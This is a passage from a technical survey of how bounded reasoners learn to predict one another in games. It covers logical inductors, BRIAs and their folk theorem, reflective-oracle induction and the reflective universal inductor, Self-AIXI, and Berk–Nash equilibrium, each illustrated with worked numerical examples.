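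The same proof works with other thresholds. If each sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 80 cents, the prices tend to 80 cents, and the fraction of true sentences so far comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that your probability for this very claim will be below 80% at 10 tomorrow morning. Growing confidence would make the claim false and growing doubt would make it true, so the only stable belief is so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

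### Reasoning about other inductors

A logical inductor is a program, so its output on a given day is a mathematical fact that another inductor can price. Suppose A and B each use an inductor to choose their moves in a repeated game. A's inductor can price the sentence "B cooperates in round n" without running B's program, which might take far longer than the round allows. It only has to write the sentence down, which is quick. If B always cooperates, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1. If B cooperates 30% of the time in a pattern that looks random to every polynomial-time method, the price tends to 0.3. B's inductor can price A's moves in the same way, so neither program has to simulate the other, and they need not share a list of traders or anything else.

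The χ sentences also show that an inductor must be slower than its traders. If a program could compute the prices for day n in polynomial time, a trader could run it to find the exact price of χₙ in advance, then buy one share if the price is below 1/2 and sell one otherwise. These orders are fixed numbers that don't react to the market, so they satisfy the continuity requirement. The trader would gain at least 50 cents on every trade and exploit the market.

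The optimal reasoner therefore still needs more computing power than the class it is defined against, as it did for the classes of programs considered earlier. But the class here consists of traders, which only look for mistakes in the prices and are not hypotheses about the opponent. The sentences they trade may concern programs of any speed, including other inductors, so an inductor can learn about reasoners as powerful as itself without having them in its class.

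Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors can replace the perfect reasoners that game theory usually assumes, but they don't work this out, and several limits of their theory matter for games.

### Limits of the guarantees

All the guarantees concern the long run. A trader with number 10 and a budget of $5 has a weight of 2⁻¹⁵ in the merged trader. The merged trader can gain at most $1 in total and lose at most $2 on the other traders, so the construction limits this trader's gains from day 10 onwards only to 3 × 2¹⁵, or $98,304. For trader number 1,000, the limit has more than 300 digits.

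No better algorithm could make the speed of convergence predictable. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's price is within the margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether a sentence is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a margin and a day after the computed one when the price is outside that margin. If the sentence isn't provable, its price converges to something below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability, so no program can compute these days.

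Logical induction does not guarantee an accurate answer to a particular question on a particular day. Its guarantees cover sequences of sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time, and an inductor may misjudge any finite number of them. An inductor's dominance over Solomonoff's mixture also holds only for its limiting prices. On every finite day an inductor is an ordinary program, so the evader from the earlier section can run it and do the opposite of what it predicts.

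The algorithm is also extremely slow. If a day's orders involve 30 sentences, the search must in principle check each candidate set of prices against 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of truth values, and the number of candidates grows much faster. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say that inductors are not meant for practical use.

Finally, an inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions, and good beliefs do not guarantee good play. Suppose two players play matching pennies, and he wins if the coins match. He plays heads in round n if his inductor's price for "she plays heads in round n" is at least 1/2 on day n. She has enough time to run his inductor, and plays heads exactly when this price is below 1/2. The sentence about her move is then a version of χₙ, so the price tends to 1/2. This forecast matches the equilibrium, but he loses every round. If he tossed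 a coin whenever the price was close to 1/2, he would win about half the rounds.

### Do inductors reach an equilibrium?

The forum post *Logical inductors converge to correlated equilibria kinda* considers players who each choose the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking that action, according to a logical inductor. The players also try other actions in a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero.

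A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over combinations of moves in which each move a player makes is a best reply to what the others do when the player makes it. The usual example is a traffic light that lets each of two drivers go half the time while the other stops. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, so going is best. This is not a Nash equilibrium of the single encounter, because players' moves in a Nash equilibrium are independent.

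The argument adapts a 1997 proof by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra about players with well-calibrated forecasts:

1. Pick a player and an action that the player takes in a lasting fraction of rounds. Sort these rounds into small groups in which the inductor's forecasts were nearly the same.
2. Logical inductors are calibrated, so within each group the opponents' actual moves occur about as often as forecast.
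3. Apart from rare exploration, the player takes the action only when it is the best reply to the forecast.
4. The opponents' overall behaviour in these rounds is a weighted average of the forecasts. If an action is a best reply to each of several distributions, it is also a best reply to any average of them.

In matching pennies, for example, the player who wants to match might play heads in some rounds after forecasting a 60% chance that the opponent plays heads, and in equally many after forecasting 80%. The opponent then plays heads in about 70% of these rounds, so heads is still the best reply.

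Step 4 needs an assumption that the post calls "no subjective dependencies". In the limit, a player's own move must not change the player's probabilities for the opponents' moves. Without this assumption the result fails, as the post shows with a variant of matching pennies. The player is an inductor that is rewarded when the coins differ, but also gets a tiny payoff ε if both show heads. The opponent is a much stronger inductor that can predict which action the player favours, but not when the player will explore.

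The opponent matches whatever the player deliberately chooses, so the player learns to play heads nearly always and receive ε. Tails looks no better to the player, since the opponent matches deliberate choices of tails too. The only Nash equilibrium is to play each side about half the time, for an average payoff of about 1/2. The outcome is not a correlated equilibrium either, because the opponent plays heads nearly always, and tails would be the better reply if the opponent's move stayed the same.

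A commenter asks whether the assumption is true in any non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players, and the post offers no proof that it is. Complete symmetry makes matters worse, because two players who run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, exploration included, always make the same move. In the prisoner's dilemma, each learns that the other makes the same move, so it expects 3/4 from cooperating and 1/4 from defecting. Both therefore cooperate, which is not a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game either. The assumption is more plausible for players of similar strength whose programs differ in detail, but nobody has shown that it holds for them.

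Even with the assumption, the result falls short of a Nash equilibrium. The post sketches a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One inductor starts with a rich trader that pushes down the expected utility of swerving on even days, and the other with one that does so on odd days. Each player learns on which days the other goes straight, and responds by swerving on those days. When the traders' money runs out, the pattern persists, because a player who goes straight on the wrong day crashes. The players end up taking turns, which is a correlated equilibrium. According to the post, there is no proof that inductors behave this way.

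Simpler learners achieve as much. *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play* notes that average play converges to correlated equilibria if every player has vanishing *swap regret*, meaning that in the long run no player would have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. Such learners only keep statistics about payoffs. An inductor could also predict opponents whose programs it knows, but the assumption of no dependencies is doubtful in that case.

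### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Any method based on an inductor has trouble estimating the expected utility of an action that a player never takes. A contract that pays only if the player takes the action is worthless if the player never does, so no trader can profit by correcting its price. Scott Garrabrant pointed out this kind of obstacle in 2017. Forced exploration helps, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rationality to require agents to randomise, so they define rationality by the rewards an agent actually receives.

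One of their examples has no consistent answer for a logically omniscient agent. Option a₀ pays 1/2, and option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ here and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would know which one it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other.

In the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option, states an estimate between 0 and 1 of the reward, and then receives the reward for that option. The rewards for the other options are left undefined. A *hypothesis* is a program that outputs an option, called its recommendation, and a number, called its promise, in each round. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in a round if the promise is higher than the agent's estimate.

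A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have tested that hypothesis by following its recommendations in some set of rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of rewards minus promises over these tests, must fall without limit in the rounds where the agent rejects it.

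For example, a hypothesis that promises 0.9 and earns 0.4 in each of ten tests has a record of −5.

One hypothesis always recommends a₀ and promises a reward of 1/2. Every test of it yields exactly 1/2, so its record is always 0, and a BRIA can reject it only finitely often. The BRIA's estimates are therefore at least 1/2 from some round on, and its average reward must, in the limit, be at least its average estimate. Since a₁ yields 0 whenever the agent chooses it, the agent must choose a₀ in nearly every round, and it does so without ever assigning a value to the option it doesn't choose.

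The same reasoning applies to bets on calculations. Suppose that in each round an agent can take a known sum or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 will earn more on average than it promises in test rounds, unless the agent can predict the digits well enough to choose test rounds where the bet tends to lose. So a BRIA learns to estimate at least 1/2, and to bet when the known sum is below 1/2.

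Oesterheld and colleagues prefer this criterion to minimising regret, the shortfall against the best option in hindsight. In one of their examples, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability with which the agent chooses it, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4, and one that always takes the second earns 1/4. The expected regret is p²/4, so the agent that always takes the second option has the least regret even though it earns the least.

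### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has a balance of imaginary money and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n.

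Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so even a poor hypothesis can eventually be tested again. But the combined allowance given to all hypotheses per round shrinks to zero, and the sum of all allowances so far bounds the agent's total overestimation. After a million rounds, the allowances sum to less than 24, so the agent's estimates have exceeded its rewards by less than 0.000024 per round on average.

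Suppose hypothesis 1 always promises 1 but earns 0.2, and hypothesis 2 promises 1/2 and earns it. Hypothesis 2 soon has enough money to bid 1/2 every time and never loses any. Hypothesis 1 can win only when its balance exceeds 1/2. It then pays its whole balance, gets 0.2 back, and must save about 0.3 from its allowance to win again. It receives about that much between rounds n and 1.35n, so the round number of each win is about 35% higher than that of the one before. In a million rounds, the agent follows hypothesis 1 fewer than 50 times.

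The construction is computable if a program can list the hypotheses, because the agent can add them one by one and has to run only finitely many at any time. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to some function g(t) in round t, the agent's running time is g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes.

This small amount of extra running time is unavoidable. Suppose an agent could run within the same time limit as the hypotheses it covers. Then some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in each round, recommend a different option, and promise 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever the agent's own estimate was below 1, but could never test it, because the hypothesis always recommends something the agent doesn't do, so the agent would not be a BRIA. For the same reason, no computable BRIA covers all computable hypotheses. When two BRIAs play each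 other, each therefore falls slightly outside the time limit on the hypotheses the other covers.

Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors with pseudorandom exploration could also be used to build BRIAs. In both theories, small advisers gain or lose credit according to their results, but a BRIA's advisers bet on rewards, and its beliefs need not be coherent.

### The folk theorem for games between BRIAs

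In a game, a BRIA's options are its moves, and its reward is its payoff in the current round. It doesn't need to know the payoffs or what the opponent is doing. A player's *pure maximin* payoff is the most the player can guarantee with a single fixed move. Any BRIA that considers at least the simplest hypotheses gets at least this much on average in the long run, because one of those hypotheses recommends the move that guarantees this payoff and promises exactly that amount, so the actual payoff is never less than promised.

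The folk theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that little else is guaranteed. For any sets of hypotheses and any distribution over combinations of moves that gives each player more than their pure maximin payoff, there are two BRIAs that cover those hypotheses and whose long-run play comes arbitrarily close to that distribution.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, the pure maximin payoff is 1/4, which a player gets by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives both players 3/4, so two BRIAs can cooperate nearly always. The proof constructs them as follows:

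- Both always estimate 1/2.
- In 96% of rounds, chosen at random, both cooperate and test nothing.
- In each remaining round, one player tests a move while the other defects. Each player tests cooperation in 1% of rounds and defection in another 1%. A test round counts for every hypothesis that recommends the tested move and promises more than 1/2.

Each player earns 0.735 on average, so the estimate of 1/2 is not too high. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 0.9 would earn 1 in an ordinary round, but it is tested only when the other player also defects. It earns 1/4 in each test, 0.65 less than it promised, and its record falls by that amount every time. Under the definition, the player is therefore justified in rejecting it.

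BRIAs care only about the current reward, so their cooperation doesn't depend on the threat of future punishment that sustains cooperation in the older folk theorems for repeated games. Oesterheld and colleagues see this result as an attraction of their theory because it allows cooperation in one-shot games where other kinds of learners end up defecting.

The same freedom permits bad outcomes. In matching pennies the pure maximin payoff is 0 because any fixed move can lose, so the theorem covers a pair of BRIAs in which one player wins 99% of the rounds. The loser could do much better by switching sides, but tests this only in rounds when the winner switches too.

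A grain of truth rules this out, because it leads Bayesian players towards an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the loser would come to predict the winner's usual move and play the opposite. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who cared only about the current round would always defect, whatever they believed. Patient players could also cooperate, but only where cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

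The difference comes from how each kind of player learns. A Bayesian with a grain of truth uses every round as evidence about the opponent. A BRIA judges a hypothesis only by the rounds in which it tests that hypothesis, and the definition allows those rounds to be unrepresentative. But a BRIA's requirements are far weaker. The two BRIAs can use different hypotheses, neither has to include the other's strategy among its own, and no oracle is involved.

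The construction in the proof requires the two BRIAs to make their random choices jointly, because one player has to defect exactly when the other runs a test. Players who each ran their own auction would not be coordinated in this way, and the theorem does not determine where their play would settle. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of BRIAs' moves converge to Nash or correlated equilibria. This cannot be true of all BRIAs, since their theorem shows that BRIAs can converge to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which is neither kind of equilibrium. A positive answer would therefore have to concern a narrower class, such as agents that choose their tests independently of each other.

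## Inductors combined with reflective oracles

A logical inductor is computable, but its guarantees about games are weak. Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle have a grain of truth, but no program can carry out their reasoning exactly. Several constructions combine the two ideas, and each gives its hypotheses or traders access to the reasoner's own forecasts.

### Reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction

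Fallenstein and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a reflective oracle would allow a version of Solomonoff induction whose hypotheses are all the programs with access to the oracle. The predictor would itself be such a program, so it could predict an environment that contains it. This predictor is the dominant mixture described earlier, and the method is called reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction.

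Kusum shows what the predictor gains from belonging to its own class. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's ordinary predictor can fail to learn this pattern. They used its predictions to choose the odd bits so that its probability for the correct bit stays well below 1 at infinitely many even positions.

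The reflective predictor always learns the pattern. Its class includes a hypothesis that predicts the even bits by the rule and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits, because a program with the oracle can estimate those forecasts. The predictor therefore gives every string at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability the hypothesis does, where L is the length in bits of a description of the rule, plus a constant. The two agree on the odd bits, so the product of the predictor's probabilities for the correct even bits never falls below 2⁻ᴸ. If L is 20, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times. The argument fails for the ordinary predictor because its forecasts are only limit-computable, so a hypothesis that copies them need not be in its class.

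The same method covers rules that give only a range for the next bit's probability, such as "between 0.6 and 0.8 after two 1s in a row". If the true probabilities stay within the ranges, the forecasts' distance from the ranges almost surely tends to 0. The expected number of forecasts that miss their range by more than ε is at most L ln 2 / (2ε²), which is about 693 for L = 20 and ε = 0.1.

It also shows that the predictor is calibrated. Suppose it keeps forecasting a 1 with probability 70%, but only half of those bits are 1s. A hypothesis that moved these forecasts slightly towards 50% would outperform the predictor by an ever larger factor, which dominance rules out. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a trader who bets against mispriced sentences. Kusum proves that the average error tends to 0 on every sequence. This also holds for weighted averages, provided that the weights depend computably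 on the forecast and their sum grows without limit. The corresponding theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues guarantees only that an inductor's average error comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and their proof of convergence needs an extra condition about feedback. But the reflective predictor has an easier task, since it sees each bit before forecasting the next.

### The reflective universal inductor

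*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces an oracle that answers questions about a single mixture instead of every program. The *reflective universal inductor*, or RUI, is a weighted mixture ρ of programs that each write a sequence of bits. These programs can query the oracle only about ρ. A query consists of a history h, a bit b and a threshold p. The oracle must answer 1 if ρ gives b a probability above p after h, and 0 if the probability is below p. If the two are equal, it may randomise.

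A reflective oracle completes programs that loop, but the RUI leaves those programs out. Suppose three programs have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first always writes 1, the second always writes 0, and the third loops. The RUI gives the first bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1 and 1/4 of being 0. After a 1, only the first program is left. A reflective oracle might complete the looping program as "always 1", which would give it a third of the weight after every 1. The 2025 paper describes such arbitrary contributions as a departure from Solomonoff's idea. It adds that they do little harm if the true environment is computable, because the guarantees of accurate prediction still hold.

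Leaving out looping programs makes the oracle more powerful. This argument and the bounds on computability below are derived here from the definition. Let the programs have weights 2⁻ⁱ, which add up to 1. We can use binary search to find the probability S that a program drawn from the mixture ever writes a first bit. To find out whether some program m halts, take the member of the mixture that runs m and then writes a bit, and let w be its weight. Simulate all the members in parallel until those that have written a bit account for more than S − w/2. If m has not halted by then, it never will, because the total would otherwise rise above S. Some members behave randomly, so we have to estimate their probabilities from many simulations, but we can make the chance of error as small as we like. A program with unlimited access to an RUI oracle can therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible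 with a limit-computable reflective oracle.

### The limit on queries

If the programs in the mixture had this power, the definition would contradict itself. Suppose the mixture included a program D, with weight w, that simulates all the other programs and writes a bit as soon as it finds that the others contribute more than S − w/4. If D writes a bit with probability q, the other programs contribute S − wq in total.

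- If q is below 1/4, the others account for more than S − w/4. D eventually finds this out and writes a bit, so q should be 1.
- If q is at least 1/4, the others never account for more than S − w/4. D then writes a bit only through an error of estimation, so q should be close to 0.

Randomising doesn't help, because D can repeat its estimates with ever greater precision. So no oracle can satisfy the definition if the mixture includes all programs.

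*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore works with a restricted class of programs. Before writing each bit, a program must compute a number N without using the oracle, and may then make at most N queries. D breaks this rule because it cannot compute in advance how many queries it will need to simulate the other programs.

The paper proves that an RUI oracle exists for every suitable choice of weights, and notes that the proof needs the limit on queries. The fixed-point argument for reflective oracles shows why. If we fix a program's coin flips, it can receive at most 2ᴺ different sequences of answers before its next bit, and for each sequence it either writes the bit or doesn't. So the probability that it writes the bit is a polynomial in finitely many of the oracle's answer probabilities, and varies continuously with them. Averaging over coin flips and programs preserves continuity.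 The mixture gives every history a positive probability, because some program prints that history, so the conditional probabilities are continuous too. Kakutani's theorem then applies as before. Without the limit, a program's chance of writing a bit could jump after an arbitrarily small change in the oracle, as D's does.

The theorem establishes existence but not a level of computability, and the paper leaves open whether the RUI for given weights is unique. Given a table of answers, a program with a halting oracle can calculate the mixture's probabilities, because it can find out how long to run the programs before running them further could add only a negligible amount. If such a program carries out the earlier search through finite tables, it converges to an RUI oracle, so some RUI oracle is at most one level above limit-computable, at Δ₃. As a lower bound, a full description of any RUI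 oracle with weights 2⁻ⁱ is enough to decide the halting problem. These bounds don't settle whether any RUI oracle is limit-computable, as some reflective oracles are.

Some researchers place the RUI about halfway between reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction and logical induction. Like the former, it is a Bayesian mixture of programs. Its programs resemble the traders in a logical inductor, which see only prices and must respond to them continuously. The programs learn only about ρ's forecasts, and the limit on queries makes their output probabilities continuous in the oracle's answers. This resemblance doesn't make the RUI computable, because the RUI, like a reflective oracle, requires a single exact fixed point, whereas a logical inductor needs only a small approximate one each day.

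### Predicting one's own actions

Each program in the mixture describes a whole universe by writing the agent's actions and percepts (the observations and rewards it receives) alternately into one sequence. The agent's belief is therefore a joint distribution over its actions and percepts, whereas AIXI only has beliefs about how its environment responds to its actions. A reflective oracle makes it easy to convert between these two kinds of belief. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that programs with such an oracle can compute the conditional probabilities of actions and percepts as well as the joint ones.

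Under a joint distribution, the agent's own action can be evidence about other players. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and suppose a player's belief is as follows:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Player defects** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 0.8, and the expected payoff is 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. If the player defects, the other cooperates with probability 0.2, and the expected payoff is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.4, so the player cooperates. A player who ignored the correlation would defect, because they would think the other was equally likely to cooperate or defect whatever they did themselves.

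*Evidential decision theory* judges an action by what it indicates as well as by what it causes. The correlations need not be put in by hand, because weights that favour short descriptions give more weight to a universe in which two players run the same program than to one in which they run unrelated programs of similar length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that Solomonoff's weights always produce some correlation between the agent's policy and its environment.

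To have a grain of truth, the mixture must include the universes that result when such agents interact. A reflective oracle makes this straightforward, because the agents and a computable environment are programs with access to the oracle, and so is their combination. The agents can also plan over an infinite future.

An RUI agent has to respect the limit on queries. It cannot use the one-query rule, because it cannot query the oracle about a program that compares two actions. Comparing the actions exactly by estimation might take infinitely many queries, so in round t the agent looks only k_t rounds ahead and accepts any action whose estimated value is close enough to the best, with an error tolerance of ε_t. Both sequences are computable. The number of queries depends only on the number of rounds, the precision and the numbers of possible actions and percepts, so the agent can compute it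 beforehand. If the environment also respects the limit, so does the universe containing several such agents, and each agent's mixture therefore gives that universe positive weight.

If k_t grows without limit and ε_t tends to 0, play converges to an approximate *subjective correlated embedded equilibrium*, in which each player acts optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its actions indicate about the others. This need not be a Nash equilibrium. The argument that logical inductors reach correlated equilibria had to assume that a player's own move doesn't change its forecast of the others' moves. Without this assumption, cooperation between similar players in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium. Players may still have wrong beliefs about actions they never take.

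The RUI also requires more agreement between players than a reflective oracle does. The weights of the mixture are part of the RUI's definition, so all agents who use it start with the same belief. Players who share a reflective oracle can start with different beliefs.

### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. AIXI plans by working out the best action in every situation that might arise. Self-AIXI instead predicts how it would behave after each action it could take now, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It learns to predict its own behaviour from its past actions, the same way it learns about its environment.

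The self-model is a mixture over a class of policies, and its predictions are reliable only if the class contains the agent's real policy. But the agent computes its policy from the mixture, and the result can easily fall outside the class, as in the evader example. Catt and colleagues left open how to find a suitable class. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to provide one, with the same tools as for the grain of truth. The dominant mixture of strategies can serve as the self-model, and a program with the oracle can estimate the value of taking an action and then behaving as the mixture predicts. The agent then uses the one-query rule to select the best action. This policy is a program with the oracle, so the self-model gives it positive weight. If the oracle is limit-computable, so is the agent.

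An agent can have consistent beliefs about itself and still make bad decisions. Suppose an agent earns 1/2 for each round it stays where it is. It can also leave, after which it must make two correct choices in a row, earning nothing in the meantime. If it succeeds, it earns 1 in every later round, and otherwise it earns nothing more. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 5, and leaving and choosing correctly is worth 7.29. But if the agent's self-model gives each correct choice a probability of only 10%, leaving seems to be worth about 0.07, so the agent stays.

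If the agent left, it would then choose correctly both times, since a small chance of later rewards is better than none. But it never leaves, so it never learns this, and its self-model remains wrong about what it would do elsewhere even as it becomes accurate about what it does.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and then relies on its self-model can fail in this way, even if its beliefs contain a grain of truth and whatever oracle its hypotheses use. The proof chooses the programming language that determines the Solomonoff weights so that the agent's beliefs are unhelpful. This refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic classes would cause the problem. Planning further and further ahead avoids it, which is why the RUI agents' horizon has to grow.

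The assumption of a common oracle is much easier to defend when an agent models itself. One designer or process produces both the agent's decisions and its predictions of those decisions, so both can use the same oracle. The same goes for the initial belief that all users of an RUI oracle must share. But when the agent predicts another agent with an oracle, there is again no guarantee that both use the same one.

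### Traders with a time-bounded oracle

*Bounded oracle induction* uses a computable oracle instead. It is a version of logical induction in which the inductor and its traders can both query a time-bounded reflective oracle.

On day t, the inductor's forecast is a probability distribution over strings of l(t) bits, each of which is one possible set of answers to l(t) yes-or-no questions. The inductor never writes this distribution down. It is a program that samples from it:

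1. With probability 2⁻ᵗ⁻³, output a completely random string.
2. Otherwise, draw a random program, the trader, and a random budget, with probability 2⁻ᵇ for a budget of b dollars.
3. Run the trader for up to f(t) steps. It outputs a condition that the string should satisfy, such as "bit 3 is 1 or bit 5 is 0".
4. Sample a string from the inductor's own distribution for day t, restricted to the strings that satisfy the condition.

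In step 4, the inductor queries the oracle about its own program and finds the probability of each successive bit by binary search. The small random component in step 1 keeps every string probable enough for the search to be accurate. If a trader takes too long or might exceed its budget, the inductor ignores the trader's condition and samples from its unrestricted distribution.

The oracle's answers have to make this circular definition consistent. For example, ignoring step 1, suppose that traders with a combined weight of 1/2 require the first bit to be 1, traders with a combined weight of 1/4 require it to be 0, and the rest impose no condition. The probability v that the first bit is 1 must then satisfy v = 1/2 + v/4, so v = 2/3.

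Each trader in effect stakes $1 a day, spread over strings in the same proportions as the distribution it would impose. If the true string is x, the trader receives, in dollars, its own probability for x divided by the inductor's. In the example, traders who demanded a 1 are in effect buying $1 worth of shares at two thirds of a dollar each, so they receive $1.50 if the first bit is 1, a gain of 50 cents, and lose their dollar otherwise. Traders who demanded a 0 lose $1 if the bit is 1 and gain $2 if it is 0. Weighted by 1/2 and 1/4, the gains and losses cancel either way, because the inductor's distribution is the weighted combination of the traders' distributions.

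The forum post *oracle induction proofs* formalizes this as a theorem that no trader with a running time below f(t) can exploit the inductor. Step 1 and the rounding in the binary searches let the combined traders gain at most 2⁻ᵗ dollars on day t, and so at most $1 in total. As in logical induction, this bound implies that no individual trader among them can exploit the inductor.

Unlike a logical inductor, an inductor with a reflective oracle doesn't have to search for prices, and its traders needn't respond to prices continuously. A trader can query the oracle about the inductor's distribution for the same day and react abruptly to the answer, because the oracle can randomise at the threshold.

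With the oracle, the inductor is only moderately slower than its traders, taking l(t)³ + f(t)·l(t) + f(t) log f(t) steps up to constant factors. But the oracle must give correct answers about programs that run somewhat longer, because checking a trader's budget takes on the order of t³·l(t)² steps. Since l(t) must be greater than t, this is more than t⁵, or 100,000 steps on day 10, before constant factors.

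*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* correctly describes such oracles as "explicitly computable" in principle, but the method described earlier requires solving a game that may have about 2ᶜ players, or more, for an oracle covering C steps. At C = 100,000, 2ᶜ has more than 30,000 digits. The inductor is fast only because the oracle does nearly all the computation.

It is also unclear whether bounded oracle induction has all the properties of logical induction. Many logical-induction traders have an equivalent here, provided they can never lose more than $1 in a day and a program can evaluate their orders quickly enough. But some proofs by Garrabrant and colleagues use traders who might lose more, and it is only conjectured that other traders could replace them. The theorem covers only exploitation by traders, not how two such inductors would play a game against each other.

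## Learning when the true opponent is not in the hypothesis class

A shared reflective oracle puts every opponent's strategy among a player's hypotheses. The other approach is to drop this requirement and ask what a player can still learn about an opponent whom no hypothesis describes. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* uses the term *non-realizable* for learning problems in which the true distribution may lie outside the learner's class. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, regard this as the normal case for an agent in the physical world. The world is far harder to compute than the agent, so any class containing an exact description of it would be intractably large. A player whose opponent has more computing power is in the same position.

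### Bayes' rule with only wrong hypotheses

Suppose a player in matching pennies believes that in every round the opponent plays heads with the same probability, either 30% or 60%. In fact the opponent tosses a fair coin. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 60%, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. After 50 heads and 50 tails, a player who started with even odds favours 60% by about 800 to 1. The player becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis because the other one fits the observed plays even worse.

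The measure of "worse" here is *relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the true distribution of what the player observes and θ is a hypothesis, it is

D(q, θ) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/θ(y)),

the average amount by which the log-probability under the truth exceeds the log-probability under the hypothesis. It is zero only if the two distributions agree. In the example it is about 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 30% hypothesis. The odds grow by a factor of roughly e to the power of the difference, 0.067, in each round. Berk proved in 1966 that beliefs concentrate in this way on the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy.

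Beliefs need not settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the two hypotheses give heads a 40% and a 60% chance, and the opponent again tosses a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 rounds, a surplus of 100 heads is ordinary and gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for 60%. An equal surplus of tails is just as likely and gives the same odds for 40%. The player is nearly always confident in one of the hypotheses but occasionally switches to the other.

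A hostile opponent can do much more damage. Suppose the player wants to match, starts with even odds on whether the opponent plays heads with probability 40% or 60%, and plays heads whenever both sides look equally good. The opponent runs the player's program and plays the opposite side. Whenever one side gets ahead in the record, the player plays that side and the opponent plays the other, so the record never strays more than one round from a tie. The player's forecasts therefore stay between 48% and 52%, and it loses every round while expecting to win at least half of them.

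### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The relative entropy of a hypothesis depends on what the player observes, which depends on what everybody does, which depends in turn on beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for players in this situation. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player has a belief that meets two conditions:

- The player's strategy is optimal given the belief.
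- The belief gives weight only to the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy, among those the player considers, when everyone follows their equilibrium strategies.

The relative entropy is weighted by how often the player takes each action, so outcomes of actions the player never takes do not count.

One of their examples has a single player, a monopolist who can charge a price of 2 or 10. The monopolist sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, for average revenues of 68 and 20. The monopolist believes demand is a − b × price plus noise, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, so the true demand function is not among the hypotheses.

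If the monopolist always charged 2, the best-fitting hypothesis would be a = 40 and b = 3. It predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist would switch to 10. If the monopolist always charged 10, the best-fitting hypotheses would be those that predict sales of 2 units at that price. One of them, a = 35 and b = 3.3, predicts sales of 28.4 units at a price of 2, for a revenue of about 57, so the monopolist would switch back.

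In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3. Under this belief, either price earns 66.67. Both sales forecasts are wrong (33.3 units instead of 34 at the low price, and 6.7 instead of 2 at the high price). But the strategy's true average revenue is also 66.67, as the monopolist expects, even though always charging 2 would earn 68.

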